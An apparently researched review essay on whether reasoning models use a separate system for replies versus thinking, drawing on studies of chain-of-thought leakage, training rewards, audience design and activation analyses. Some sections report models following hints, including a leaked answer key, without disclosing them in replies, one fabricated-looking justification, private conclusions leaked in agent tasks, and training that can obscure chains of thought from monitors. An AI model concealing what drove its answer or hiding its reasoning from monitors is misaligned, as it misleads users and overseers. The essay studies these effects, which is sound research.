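Self-talk also appears in replies. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 25 configurations of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, in think mode and no-think mode. The researchers discarded any separate thinking text and used a judge model to check the replies for four faults. One was "chain-of-thought leakage", which meant draft analysis, self-correction or explicit thinking markers in the text meant for the user. Polished explanations did not count as leakage.

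All 25 configurations gave more faulty replies in no-think mode than in think mode, and the difference exceeded 20 percentage points in 17 of them. The most common fault was leaked deliberation, which appeared in 47.4% of Kimi-K2.6's no-think replies and 0.1% of its think-mode replies. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.3% and zero.

Wang and colleagues selected prompts that tended to produce the faults, with particular attention to difficult no-think replies, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, and the selection may have widened the gap between modes. But Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 answered the same prompts, and the contrast between them still shows that switching off thinking does not force a model to deliberate in its reply.

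The result counts against a simple version of a separate speaking system, in which everything after the closing think tag comes from machinery that can only write text addressed to a reader. It is consistent with less rigid versions, such as one in which the thinking machinery stays active in the reply when it had no chance to run earlier. It is also consistent with a single shared policy that deliberates wherever a problem requires it.

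### Which rewards reach which text

Of the developers' documents, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives the most direct explanation of why the two channels differ in tone. It describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the same model with extended thinking on or off, but says that its thinking sounds more detached and less personal than its usual replies. Anthropic says this is because it did not apply its standard character training to the thinking. It wanted the model to have as much freedom as possible in reaching an answer.

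The programmer Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's description of character training for earlier Claude models. The model writes several responses to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a set of character traits. Anthropic then trains a preference model on the rankings and uses it to teach Claude the traits. Anthropic thinks such traits affect how a model reacts to new and difficult situations, so leaving the thinking out of this training could change more than the tone of the thinking.

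OpenAI trains its models' thinking for a different purpose from their answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to think productively using its chain of thought. OpenAI says its GPT-5 reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, which would appear in the text as backtracking and verification. OpenAI chose not to train o1's chain of thought to satisfy user preferences, because it wanted to monitor reasoning that the model could express freely.

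Some training does shape the thinking directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching its o-series models the text of safety specifications and training them to reason explicitly about those rules before answering. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also shaped the thinking.

| Training | Covered the thinking | Covered the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, accuracy reward | No | Yes |
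| DeepSeek-R1, language reward | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness reward | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, harmlessness reward | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, character training | No | Yes |
| OpenAI o-series, deliberative alignment | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss, safety standards for final output | No | Yes |

"Covered" here refers to the text that the training assessed or demonstrated. A reward that reads only the reply still changes the thinking, and a short calculation shows how. Let x be the request, z the thinking passage and y the reply, and suppose the reward r(y) depends on the reply alone. Let R(z) be the average reward of the replies that follow a given thinking passage, and b the average reward across all responses to the request. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update due to thinking passage z is proportional to

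(R(z) − b) ∇ log p_θ(z | x)

where ∇ log p_θ(z | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that passage more probable. Training encourages z if it tends to lead to better replies than average. If two passages lead to equally good replies, their multipliers are equal, however different they sound. A reward for correct answers therefore gives the model no direct reason to remove "wait" from its thinking. A reward for a pleasant tone in the reply acts on the words of the reply themselves.

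In no-think mode there is no z. If the reward covers only correctness, deliberation in the reply doesn't lower the reward, and training will encourage it whenever it improves the answer. Wang and colleagues' training runs on two small Qwen3-VL models fit this account. After reinforcement learning for correctness alone, the share of no-think replies with leaked deliberation rose from 25.8% to 33.8% in the 4-billion-weight model and from 23.4% to 31.5% in the 8-billion-weight model. When the reward also included penalties for the four faults, the shares were 24.5% and 17.2%, even though the penalties could subtract at most 0.1 from the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

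The same calculation shows how a penalty on replies can affect the thinking. If a certain kind of thinking makes a penalised reply more likely, R(z) falls and training discourages it. In line with this, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* describes experiments in which penalising a property of a model's output also suppressed that property in the chain of thought.

Developers in 2026 still try to keep some rewards from depending on the thinking, but they do not always succeed. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought, but found it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well the reasoning could be monitored. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which reported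 exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers can't assume that the rewards for any of these models depended only on the replies.

### Why different training does not imply separate machinery

We can learn from statements about training which text a developer put under pressure, but not which weights changed in response. In the shared toy model described earlier, training on the tone of replies could adjust only v, the vector that the marker adds. The channels would then sound different but share all their other machinery. The same training could instead build a new component that is active only in replies. Both outcomes are consistent with Anthropic's explanation of Claude's detached thinking. Every hypothesis therefore predicts a difference in register, so finding one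 does not favour any of them.

Even a more extreme difference in register would not be evidence of a separate speaking system. *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (2026) reports training Chinese language models to think in Classical Chinese, a compact literary form, while their final answers stayed short and direct. The thinking passages became shorter, and fewer responses ended without an answer. A comparison with compact modern Chinese confirmed that the shortening was central to the benefit. The experiment shows that developers can set the register of the thinking without imposing it on the answer. A shared policy could learn from the marker which register to use.

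### An ability that appears in only one channel

A difference in ability between the two channels would be stronger evidence of a separate speaking system than a difference in register. If a model could do something in its replies but not in its thinking, even with the same content, a marker that only shifted tone would not explain it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this test by asking models to follow simple formatting instructions in either channel.

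One study paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning with six kinds of instruction, such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas, using the JSON data format or reasoning in a given language. The instruction applied to the model's thinking in one condition and to reasoning it had to write out in its reply in the other. Both conditions used the same questions and instructions, and software checked whether the text complied.

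Across six open models, compliance with instructions averaged 15.6% in the thinking and 57.3% in the reply. None of the models ever followed the instructions to use capitals or JSON in their thinking, though gpt-oss-120b used JSON in 75% of its replies. But DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language in its thinking, so models can follow some instructions there, and the gap between thinking and reply depends on what the instruction asks for.

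Two features of the experiment probably enlarge the gap. When the instruction applied to the reply, the model could solve the problem in its thinking and then concentrate on the format. When it applied to the thinking, the model had to do both at once. Compliance in the thinking was lower on harder question sets, even after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning, which fits this explanation. The word limits also came from the lengths of thinking passages, so replies, which are usually shorter, could meet them more easily.

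Even with these advantages for the reply, a score of zero for capitals is striking, because all of these models can write in capitals. When Kwon and colleagues told the models that their thinking had broken the instruction and had them try again, compliance rose but stayed below 45% for every model.

Fine-tuning produced better evidence about the cause. The researchers rewrote the thinking in some of gpt-oss-20b's responses to follow the instructions, and trained the model on the results. After 238 examples, overall compliance in the thinking rose from 11% to 27%, and compliance with the instruction to use capitals rose from zero to 35%. Compliance with the JSON instruction reached only 9%. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44%, but accuracy on the questions fell to 68%, from 77% before any fine-tuning. The model could probably already write in capitals, since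 a few hundred examples are unlikely to have taught it that from nothing. The training more likely made it use that ability in its thinking, where earlier training had seldom called for it. A shared core with a gate could account for this. So could channel-conditioned style, if the marker affects which instructions the policy acts on as well as its tone.

A stricter experiment would give the model the same worked solution in both conditions and ask it only to rewrite that solution in capitals, once in the thinking channel and once in the reply. The experimenter could also write the first few sentences in capitals and let the model continue. If the model carried on in capitals in both channels, the failures that Kwon and colleagues observed would reflect a weak tendency to start writing in capitals. If it kept returning to ordinary text in the thinking channel, despite the instruction and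 the example, that would be evidence against the proposal that both channels have equal access to the ability.

Showing that a model has two systems would also require finding an ability that appears in its thinking but is missing from its replies. Checking and revising are poor candidates, because Wang and colleagues found self-correction in many no-think replies. Replies also leave out material that the thinking contains, but the model may still have been able to express it.

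## Whether the reply is shaped for a reader

A reply-specific component counts as communicative only if it uses information about a receiver to choose what to say or how to say it. The receiver could be a particular user, a kind of reader described in the request, or an imagined typical reader. Linguists who study how people adapt their speech and computer scientists who train artificial agents to exchange messages have developed tests for this and found some ways the tests can mislead.

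### Speech designed for an audience

The linguist Bell argued in *Language style as audience design* (1984) that people change their style mainly in response to their listeners. One of his examples is public radio in New Zealand, where several stations sometimes broadcast from the same studios. Newscasters who switched between stations during the day read the news in a consistently different style for each. Bell thinks it implausible that they paid more attention to their speech on one station than on another. They presumably had one system for producing speech and adapted it to each audience. A language model could shape a reply for its reader in the same way, so evidence that it does so would be compatible with channel-conditioned style.

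Bell also describes an experiment that changed only the listener's identity. People in Thailand spoke to two native speakers of standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. They used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the ethnically Chinese listener, even though this made their speech less like the listener's. They were responding to what they expected of the listener. A language model also has to rely on expectations, because its only information about the reader is the text in its context.

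Bell predicts that speakers adapt their style most to an addressee, whom they know about, accept as a participant and address directly. They adapt less to an auditor, whom they know about and accept but don't address, and still less to an overhearer, whom they know about but don't accept as a participant. He predicts no effect from an eavesdropper, whose presence the speaker doesn't know about. In a reasoning model, the user is the addressee of the reply. A developer who monitors the thinking would be an overhearer if the context mentioned the monitoring, and an eavesdropper otherwise. By analogy, the thinking might adapt slightly to a reader whom the context mentions, but less than the reply adapts to the user.

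Speech can also suit an audience without varying between listeners. In shops and restaurants, where encounters are brief, staff tend to use a "house style" suited to the normal customer. Training on the preferences of typical users could give a model a house style too. Its replies would be shaped for a reader, but they might not change if the prompt described a different one.

The psychologist Willem Levelt (1989) divided speaking into planning a message, formulating it in words and articulating it. A language model has little need for the third stage, since software displays the tokens. It might do the other two in different channels, using its thinking to decide which facts the reader needs and its reply to put them into words.

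### Messages that inform without communicating

A reply that accurately reports the thinking might seem communicative for that reason alone. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that an agent's messages can be informative even when they have almost no influence on the receiver. They distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend statistically on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes the receiver's behaviour. An agent with observation o and policy π shows positive listening if, for some message m,

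‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where 0 is an empty message and the bars measure the difference in expected behaviour.

The researchers trained pairs of agents to play a simple game. In each round, both agents saw new random payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is zero if the message carries no information about the action. The table gives the results for games with two actions per player.

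| Training condition | Information in the message about the sender's action |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Each agent receives random messages instead | 0.198 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

In normal training, the agents' messages carried information about their moves. The messages were just as informative when the other agent never received them, so their usefulness to the receiver could not be the reason. In 89.3% of test games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action. This information came from the shared layers, which sorted situations by the action they called for. The message output used the same layers, so it reflected this sorting even without any training of its own.

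A language model's reply could carry information about its reasoning for the same reason. The experiment also shows that a more separate speaking system does not necessarily communicate more. The agents with a separate network for messages came closest to having such a system, but their messages carried the least information.

A researcher can apply the listening test to a language model by using a description of the reader as the message and checking whether it changes the reply. Passing this test would not prove much, since a reply to a child could pass merely by mentioning the child. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses an even looser definition, which counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. If a probe (a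 simple classifier trained on a model's activations) could detect whether the described reader is a child, the model might meet this looser definition, but that would not show that it uses the information to choose its words.

### Hints that appear only in the thinking

If a model shapes its replies for a reader, it may mention something in its thinking and leave it out of the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happened when models were given hints that pointed to wrong answers. The study tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA. It used six kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an earlier answer, a visual pattern, metadata, a grading rule and an answer key obtained without authorisation.

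Young analysed only the 10,506 responses, out of about 35,000, in which the models chose the hinted answer. A text counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained any of a few keywords, such as "professor" or "expert" for the professor's opinion and "stolen" or "leaked" for the answer key.

| | Reply acknowledges the hint | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking acknowledges the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
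| **Thinking does not** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Young uses the term "thinking-answer divergence" for cases where only one of the two texts, the thinking or the reply, acknowledges a hint, and distinguishes this from unfaithful thinking. The study did not measure faithfulness, which is whether the thinking accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. A model could mention a hint in its thinking but choose the hinted answer for another reason. The thinking is also generated text, so comparing it with the reply shows only what the model wrote in each place.

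The 121-to-1 ratio of thinking-only to reply-only cases is weaker evidence of a filter than it looks. The difference between those two counts always equals the difference between the channel totals (5,820 − 48 = 9,222 − 3,450), so the imbalance reflects only that thinking passages contain the keywords more often. They have many more chances to, since they typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens and some keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", are ordinary words. If acknowledgments in the two channels had occurred independently at their overall rates, there would have been even more thinking-only cases, about 6,194.

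Brevity explains many of the omissions. Young read more than 60 cases, and in the models with the most divergence the usual reply was a single letter, which leaves out the hint along with everything else. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 replies contained a hint keyword. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the model acknowledged it in its thinking but not in its reply in 94.4% of cases. When the hint was an unauthorised answer key, the figure was 95.9%. A system that chose what to tell the reader would probably treat these two hints differently.

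Across all 12 models, the thinking-only rate varied with the kind of hint. It was 38.7% for the professor's opinion and 62.7% for the answer key, as one would expect if the models avoided admitting to something improper. But the highest rate, 72.2%, was for following an earlier answer, which isn't improper. The keyword lists also differed between hints, so some of these differences may come from the scoring. The models may also have left the hint out of their replies, as a considerate writer might, because it was in the prompt and the reader already knew it.

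The share of thinking-only cases ranged from 19.6% in Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% in Step-3.5-Flash. An output limit cut off 27% of Step-3.5-Flash's responses, which probably raised its figure somewhat. Young suggests, but did not test, that training causes the divergence, because rewarding correct answers gives a model no reason to mention a hint in its reply.

One reply from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to explain by brevity. In its thinking about a medical question, the model found support for one answer, then chose a different one suggested by a hint. Its reply defended that choice with a biological mechanism that had not appeared in the thinking. This looks like a justification made up for a reader, but a language model that has just stated an answer is likely to continue with plausible reasons for it, whoever is reading.

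### Private conclusions in both channels

A privacy study, *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found much less difference between the channels. The researchers built 1,000 tasks in which a model could combine harmless pieces of information into a private conclusion that the task didn't need. In their example, a user asks for an expense report that will go to a manager. The tools return a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete agreements. An assistant that combined these could reveal in the report that the user was looking for a new job.

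Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash performed the tasks with thinking switched on. For each response, two judge models checked separately whether the thinking and the reply stated or clearly implied the private conclusion.

| | Reply leaks | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking leaks** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **Thinking does not** | 402 | 303 |

Taken together, these models show little sign of a strong filter that acts only on the reply. A filter that removed private conclusions before the reply would produce many leaks that appear only in the thinking and few that appear only in the reply, but the two counts are nearly equal. The reply revealed the private conclusion 87% of the time when the thinking contained it, and 57% of the time when the thinking did not.

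But the near-symmetry does not hold for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked in 90.4% of its thinking passages and 79.3% of its replies, which could reflect some filtering. Gemini-3.5-Flash instead leaked more often in its replies (80.8%) than in its thinking passages (67.7%). Young notes that proprietary models expose their thinking after varying amounts of processing, so the Gemini passages may not include everything the model wrote.

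Judging errors could also account for many of the one-channel leaks. In a manual check, people agreed with the automated judgements of task completion and leakage 90.3% of the time. If each label had an independent 9.7% chance of being wrong, errors would put 17.5% of the pairs (2 × 0.097 × 0.903) in the one-channel groups even if the two channels always matched. The actual share was 21%. The 17.5% figure is a rough estimate, since the judges may have been more or less accurate on thinking text than on replies.

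A filter might also exist but not have been triggered. The ordinary prompt did not specify which conclusions were private, and a model that did not treat a conclusion as private would have no reason to withhold it.

The two studies used different tasks and had no models in common, which helps to explain their results. A letter is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, while an expense report has to describe what the tools returned. Omission seems to depend heavily on the task and the model, which is hard to reconcile with a general filter between thinking and reply.

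### Varying the reader

Neither study changed the reader, so neither can show that information about a reader affected the reply. A more direct experiment would describe a ten-year-old in one request and a specialist in the other, as suggested earlier, and score both channels. Let s(c, r) be a score for the text in channel c when the request describes reader r, for example the percentage of technical terms that the text explains. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

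I = [s(reply, child) − s(reply, specialist)] − [s(thinking, child) − s(thinking, specialist)]

If replies explain 80% of the terms for the child and 20% for the specialist, while the thinking explains 10% in both cases, I is 60 percentage points. A general difference in register between the channels cancels out, because each bracket compares texts from the same channel.

The word "child" could prompt a model to use simple language even if the model doesn't represent anyone as its reader. Bell's audience roles suggest a control in which the same ten-year-old is the person asking, a bystander while a specialist asks, or only the subject of the question. A model that designs its text for an audience should adapt most to the child who asks and less to the bystander. If a model simplifies its reply equally in all three cases, it is probably responding to the word "child".

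Averaging over questions could hide a real effect. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always takes the other agent's message into account, but whose best response depends on each game's payoffs. Its actions look unrelated to the messages when averaged over many games. Similarly, writing for a child may lengthen one reply by adding an explanation and shorten another by removing detail, leaving the average length unchanged. Researchers should therefore compare the replies to the two readers question by question.

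A finding of no effect could mean that the model has a house style. Bell suggests that service staff adapt to individual customers only when an encounter lasts long enough, so the experiment should include conversations of several turns in which the reader's messages reveal who they are. Experimenters could also give both versions of a reply to children and test what they understood. If the children understood the version written for a child better, the adaptation would be useful to its intended reader.

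All three hypotheses allow for replies that change with the reader. They differ more in their predictions about the model's thinking, especially when it drafts part of its reply there.

| Hypothesis | Thinking that solves the problem | Drafts of the reply within the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-conditioned style | Some adaptation, in the same direction as the reply | Adapted much as the reply is, though in a rougher style |
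| Shared core with a gate | Little adaptation | Well adapted if drafting operates the gate; otherwise little |
| Separate speaking system, active only in the reply | Little adaptation | Less well adapted than the reply, even with the same content |

The first column is weaker evidence than the second. A shared policy could learn not to shape its text for a reader while solving a problem, since nobody is being addressed then, so a large interaction would not be enough to establish a separate speaking system. Drafts give a fairer comparison because the model has the same task in both channels.

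### Planning the reply inside the thinking

Thinking passages often contain comments on how to construct the reply, and some of these take the reader into account. In one case Young quotes, gpt-oss-120b decided in its thinking not to say that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence that the model planned to suppress part of its reasoning. The reason the model gave for the omission was its effect on the reader. In Levelt's terms, the model did this planning in the thinking channel and the formulating in the reply.

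Qiao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that thinking helps models decide what to disclose. They told models to limit the response to what suited the recipient, the purpose and the task. With thinking off, this instruction only lowered leakage in replies from 89.4% to 88.0%. With thinking on, leakage fell from 81.4% to 71.4%, although the models completed slightly fewer tasks. The benefit may have had little to do with the recipient, since a different instruction, to report only what the task required, lowered leakage to 69.8%.

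A separate speaking system could therefore be active in both the thinking and the reply, whenever the model plans or drafts something for a reader. Comparing all the thinking text with all the reply text would then blur the difference between thinking and speaking. Researchers would do better to separate the thinking sentences where the model works on the problem from those where it plans the reply, and then test whether the planning sentences are more like the reply than like the rest of the thinking.

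Researchers could also swap thinking passages to find out where information about the reader takes effect. The model would first think about the same question twice, once for a child and once for a specialist. The researchers would then insert each passage after each description of the reader, giving four combinations, and let the model write the reply. If the reply suited the reader in the description whichever passage came before it, the model would be adapting to the reader as it wrote the reply. If the reply suited the reader the passage was written for, most of the adaptation would come from the passage. In that case, a researcher who ablated components only while the model wrote its reply could miss the ones that take the reader into account.

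## Differences in internal activations and features

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record its activations at every token of the thinking and the reply, then compare the two sets. The simplest comparison uses the difference-in-means direction, found by subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's.

### A direction from thinking to reply

Steven Durr and Andy Arditi compared thinking passages with the replies that follow them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to imitate R1. This is the most direct test of that contrast, but it covers only one model and is reported in a draft on Durr's blog, durrcommasteven.

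Durr used 100 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test and 100 questions from each of several subjects in MMLU. He took one response to each, recorded the residual stream after every layer, and labelled each token by the side of the closing think tag on which it fell. If μ is the average activation of a set of tokens, the direction at layer l is

δ^l = μ^l_reply − μ^l_thinking

To place a single token along this direction, he scaled δ^l to length 1, written δ̂^l, and computed the projection

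p_t^l = ⟨h_t^l, δ̂^l⟩

where h_t^l is the activation at token t and the brackets stand for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A higher projection means that the activation lies further towards the reply side.

Part of the separation follows from how the direction is defined. On the tokens that define it, the average projection of the reply tokens exceeds that of the thinking tokens by exactly the length of δ^l, whatever the two sets contain. The definition does not determine where in a response the change happens. In the layers that Durr plotted (5, 15 and 25), the average projection was negative during the thinking and jumped to positive at the closing tag. If the direction tracked position in the sequence, or growing confidence in an answer, the projection would more likely rise gradually through the thinking. The jump suggests a response to the tag, or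 to the change in the text that begins there.

The separation appeared at about layer 5 and grew in later layers. Differences in vocabulary could have caused it, since thinking contains more tokens such as "wait" and each token has its own typical activation. To test this, Durr averaged the activations of each token that occurred in both channels, separately for each channel, and subtracted the midpoint of the two averages from every occurrence. For example, if "so" averaged 2 along some direction in thinking and 6 in replies, its adjusted averages would be −2 and +2. A token with the same average in both channels would not contribute to the separation.

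On 100 GSM8K prompts, the adjusted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Word frequency therefore explains little of the difference. But this control does not remove the influence of the surrounding text. A "so" in self-talk is surrounded by different words than a "so" in a numbered solution, and attention carries information about those words into its activation.

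Replies are also easier to predict than thinking passages. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a measure based on token log-probabilities was 3 to 20% higher in replies. A direction that tracked how predictable the next token was would therefore also separate replies from thinking. Adjusting for token identity would not rule out this explanation.

Durr also tested whether the direction depends on the reply coming later than the thinking and after the model has worked out the answer. He used a template with an empty thinking block, so the reply starts roughly where the thinking would have started, before the model has done any work. On GSM8K, the direction from thinking to these immediate replies had a cosine of 0.86 with the original direction. Position and a finished answer seem to contribute little, at least on easy problems.

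The direction changed with the subject. Directions from mathematical subjects resembled one another, as did those from non-mathematical subjects such as philosophy and history, but directions from different groups were less similar. Every pair had a cosine above 0.32. If all directions had the same length, and each were the sum of a part common to all subjects and a part specific to its own subject, with all these parts at right angles, the cosine between two directions would equal the common part's share of the squared length. A cosine of 0.32 would put that share at about a third.

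Durr does not know why the subjects differ. If the marker added the same vector everywhere, the cosines would be close to 1. The text of the replies is a plausible source of the differences, because replies about mathematics contain formulas and steps while replies about history contain paragraphs. The subjects probably also share a component, since the jump at the closing tag in college physics still appeared along a single direction averaged over all MMLU subjects.

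### Steering with the direction

If this direction helps to cause the difference in writing, adding it to the activations should make the model write as though it were in the other channel. Durr tested this on 300 new mathematics prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote up to 100 tokens of thinking and, with the thinking block closed immediately, up to 100 tokens of reply. He then put each text in the other's context and measured how much less probable it became. Let ℓ be the log-probability of a text. The share of the gap that steering closes is

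(ℓ_steered − ℓ_swapped) / (ℓ_own − ℓ_swapped)

If a text has a log-probability of −50 in its own context and −150 in the swapped one, steering that raises the second figure to −110 closes 0.4 of the gap.

That was about the best single-layer result for steering from reply towards thinking. The best result for steering from thinking towards reply was about 0.1. Both figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because Durr chose the strength that worked best at each layer. They also lack a comparison with a random direction of the same size, which would have shown how much any push achieves. He obtained more consistent changes by steering at several layers at once, but judged these only by reading the outputs. In his examples, where he steered layers 15 to 19, the model wrote exploratory text in the reply channel and listed steps inside the think tags.

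In the shared toy model described earlier, adding v to the thinking state would close the whole gap. The experiment is therefore evidence against a very simple form of channel-conditioned style, in which the marker adds one fixed vector at one layer, but it provides little evidence about more realistic forms. A transformer's later layers can still attend to the marker after the steering and push the activations back, which would explain why steering several layers worked better. The immediate replies also did not follow any thinking text, so the test mixes the difference between channels with the difference between think mode and no-think mode.

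Models of this kind may also respond poorly to some types of steering. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related reasoning-distilled model. The models they compared included the one Durr used. However, the backtracking vector described earlier, which Ward, Lin and colleagues took from the base model, does steer the model Durr used. According to their post, they computed it at layer 10 from five-token windows beginning 12 tokens before the model started to backtrack. A direction for one well-defined behaviour may thus steer a model better than an average over everything that differs between two channels.

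### A switch that worked on short prompts

Durr also looked for the component that starts the shift. He used two templates that were identical except that one ended after the opening think tag and the other after an empty thinking block. At the final token, he swapped the outputs of one attention head at a time between the two and measured how far the activation in the last layer moved.

On short prompts, head 17 in layer 2 accounted for nearly all of the shift. It attended either to the first token or, on the blank line after the closing tag, to that blank line itself. A gate driven by the marker might behave this way, and the head comes before the layers where the separation emerges. Durr built a "reason" vector and an "answer" vector from what the head would output in each case. Adding these vectors showed promise on short prompts but seemed to have no effect on longer ones, where the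 head also stopped dominating the results.

The failure on longer prompts shows that this head is not a general switch, but several parts together could still act as a gate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) argues that patching a single token position is not enough for reasoning that unfolds over many tokens, and presents evidence that several heads jointly support such reasoning. On a longer prompt, heads at several positions may carry the information that a single head carries on a short prompt.

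### Features in think mode and no-think mode

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, used sparse autoencoders to compare the think and no-think modes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They produced no-think responses by forcing the thinking block to stay empty. Their think-mode data were 1,024-token sequences intended to capture the reasoning, so in effect they compared thinking text with solutions written without it.

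Their autoencoders turned each activation x from layer 13 into a list of 65,536 feature strengths, set all but the 20 strongest to zero, and rebuilt the activation from the remainder:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Cheng and colleagues trained one autoencoder on 108 million tokens from think mode and another on 65 million from no-think mode, all from the model's work on a large collection of mathematics problems. They added up each feature's strength over competition problems at three levels of difficulty and studied the 20 features with the highest totals in each mode.

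In think mode, these features had an average strength of about 9.0 and a maximum of about 75. In no-think mode, the average was about 11.7 and the maximum about 60. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking relies on a few intense features and that direct answering is more diffuse. But the two autoencoders had different training data and batch sizes, which can change the scale of their features. The higher peak in think mode might also reflect larger activations overall. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that activation vectors in two Qwen3 models were consistently longer in think mode than in no-think mode.

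The strongest think-mode feature, number 4416, responded to intermediate calculations and to phrases such as "Wait, let's see". The strongest no-think feature, number 10770, responded to LaTeX, the code for typesetting mathematics. On the easy problems, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest responses in think mode, while feature 10770 accounted for 37 in no-think mode. On the hard problems, each feature accounted for all 100 in its own mode.

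Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking follows a stable pathway while direct answering adapts to the task. A simpler explanation is that the problem sets differed in size, with 40 easy problems and 503 hard ones. The 100 strongest responses are more extreme when they are drawn from many more tokens, so the feature that reaches the highest values will tend to fill the list. The contrast between verbal thinking and symbolic answering also depends heavily on the 40 easy problems. On those problems, mathematical symbols made up 22.3% of the tokens that activated the top features in no-think mode and 15.6% in think mode, but at medium difficulty the shares were 14.5% and 14.6%.

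To test what the features do, Cheng and colleagues suppressed three of them, one at a time, while the model was writing inside the thinking block. They multiplied each feature's strength by 1 − α, with α from 0.1 to 1.

| Effect of suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" or "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| LaTeX expressions, per 1,000 tokens | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
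| Boxed answers retained | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Suppressing any of the three features damaged the formal output, even though the features affected self-talk differently. Cheng and colleagues infer that the model does not use independent modules for reasoning and formatting. If they are right, this is evidence against a separate system for formatting answers, but not against one for communicating with a reader.

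The inference is weaker than the table suggests, because general damage to the model could produce the same pattern. The outputs became far longer and more repetitive, and a model stuck in a loop writes few formulas and may never reach the point where it would box an answer. The three suppressed features were the most active ones on the easy problems, so suppressing them removed a lot of the activation. Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with random features of similar strength, so we can't tell whether formatting is especially sensitive to these three. They also didn't give the intact and altered models the same thinking text, so a failure in the final answer could have come entirely from bad thinking.

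The labels of such features also need testing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90% of the features. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to help find non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None met their strict criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

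Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to sparsity. Suppose an activation contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction, and a reasoning process spread evenly over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 in each. The two parts are equally large, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every strength, stopping at zero, leaves the cue at 0.8 and deletes the reasoning. Feature 4416 may detect a cue like this. A researcher could check by inserting "Wait, let's see" into a finished solution to see whether the feature activates.

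### One dictionary for both conditions

Feature numbers also can't be compared across the separate dictionaries. An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a feature's number is only its place in the list. Feature 4416 in the think-mode dictionary has no connection with feature 4416 in the no-think dictionary. That the two strongest features have different numbers is therefore not evidence that the modes use different parts of the model.

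Different features would appear even if the modes were identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights. In one case with 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30% of them. Top-K autoencoders, the type Cheng and colleagues used, depended more on the starting weights than an older type did.

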